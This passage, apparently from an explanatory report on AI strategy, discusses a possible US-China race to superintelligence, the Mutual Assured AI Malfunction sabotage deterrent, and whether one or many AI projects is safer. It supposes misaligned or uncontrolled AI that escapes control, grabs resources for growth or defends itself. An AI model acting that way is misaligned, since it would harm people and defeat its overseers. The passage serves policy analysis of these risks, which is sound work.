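It is unclear whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and note that the American government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They think most of the talk of a race comes from the United States, and that this talk could push China into one. Jedlička describes the same process in a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it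 fail.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries can hold one another back by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it finished. The rivals would have a reason to do so whether or not the country could control its AI, because it could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate them, and an uncontrolled one could kill them.

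The possible responses form a ladder of increasing severity:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and get into its staff's devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

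Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by telling one another what would provoke each response and by building large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs ordinary commercial AI.

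MAIM would limit any one country's lead and also give foreign governments a prepared way to disable a data centre whose owner had lost control of it.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would stay stable, because countries may not always be able to see and damage one another's projects. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Projects are easy to find while they need many thousands of chips. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A government could hide a project of that size much more easily.

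The threat also has to be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think either country might risk war if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. That would make the threat least believable early on, when sabotage is most likely to work, and most believable when the AI may already be able to defend itself.

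It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI takes over research gradually, without a single event comparable to a nuclear launch. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, a government following this strategy might already have to decide whether to act.

Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that its target may not recognize it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise sabotage. A developer that mistakes it for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's determination. The developer might also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

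Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. If repeated attacks halved the speed of a project one year from its goal, it would still get there in two years. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would not last indefinitely, and they want countries to use the time to agree on ways to check one another's work.

### One project or many

The main argument for having fewer AI projects is that someone could then enforce a slower and safer pace. A project with no close rivals can stop for six months to investigate a warning, while one of ten equally advanced projects would fall behind unless it persuaded the other nine to stop too. In a related argument, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could use part of it for alignment work and negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

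Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence first without starting a war. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use the lead to improve safety, as the plan requires. A monopoly could also help someone become a dictator at home. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a single national project would be an obvious target. Satellites could see it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens.

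The argument for having many projects is that no single mistake or group of owners would then determine the whole outcome. The makers of a single all-powerful AI would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. With several AIs of similar strength, developers could learn from an early failure and replace the faulty system with a better one, as engineers usually do with a new technology. Buterin similarly warns against a single dominant AI because nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about his alternative, spreading defensive technology, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

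Which side is right depends partly on whether one aligned AI can protect people from misaligned ones. Suppose each project has an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI. With five projects, the chance that all five AIs are misaligned is only 0.2 per cent, but the chance that at least one is misaligned is 83 per cent. Five projects are therefore far safer than one if a single aligned AI is enough to contain the others, but far more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can do irreparable harm. A monopoly that used its extra time well might also cut its own risk from 30 per cent to 10, which competing projects would find hard to match.

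Competition could weaken helpful AIs even if they start in a good position. Suppose AIs with half of all resources put everything into growth and double their resources each year. The other AIs spend some of their resources on helping people and grow by 90 per cent a year. The helpful AIs' share of the total falls from 50 per cent to 37 per cent after ten years, and to 7 per cent after 50. Laws or taxes could offset the difference, but only if someone could still enforce them on the fastest-growing AIs. Strong defences might prolong this competition, because they would stop well-meaning AIs as well as hostile ones from subduing their rivals.

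Barnett and Scher rate four possible arrangements by how much of each danger they involve:

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| One American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

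These ratings come from two researchers who think the present course will probably lead to extinction, and other experts would rate the risks differently. But the two researchers give a single national project the same high rating for loss of control as today's competing companies. In their view, reducing the number of projects does little good if the remaining one is still rushed.

They therefore prefer an international halt, which could last for decades while researchers learned to make advanced AI safe. Governments would first need to know where the important chips are and be able to stop dangerous work on them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt and nobody could yet verify that a rival had stopped.

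Countries could take the smaller step of sharing methods of aligning AI, which would require little trust between them. Rendall and colleagues want them to do this, since no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would make each project less likely to fail without changing the number of projects. But developers would still need enough time to use the methods, and they might not have it in an unregulated race.
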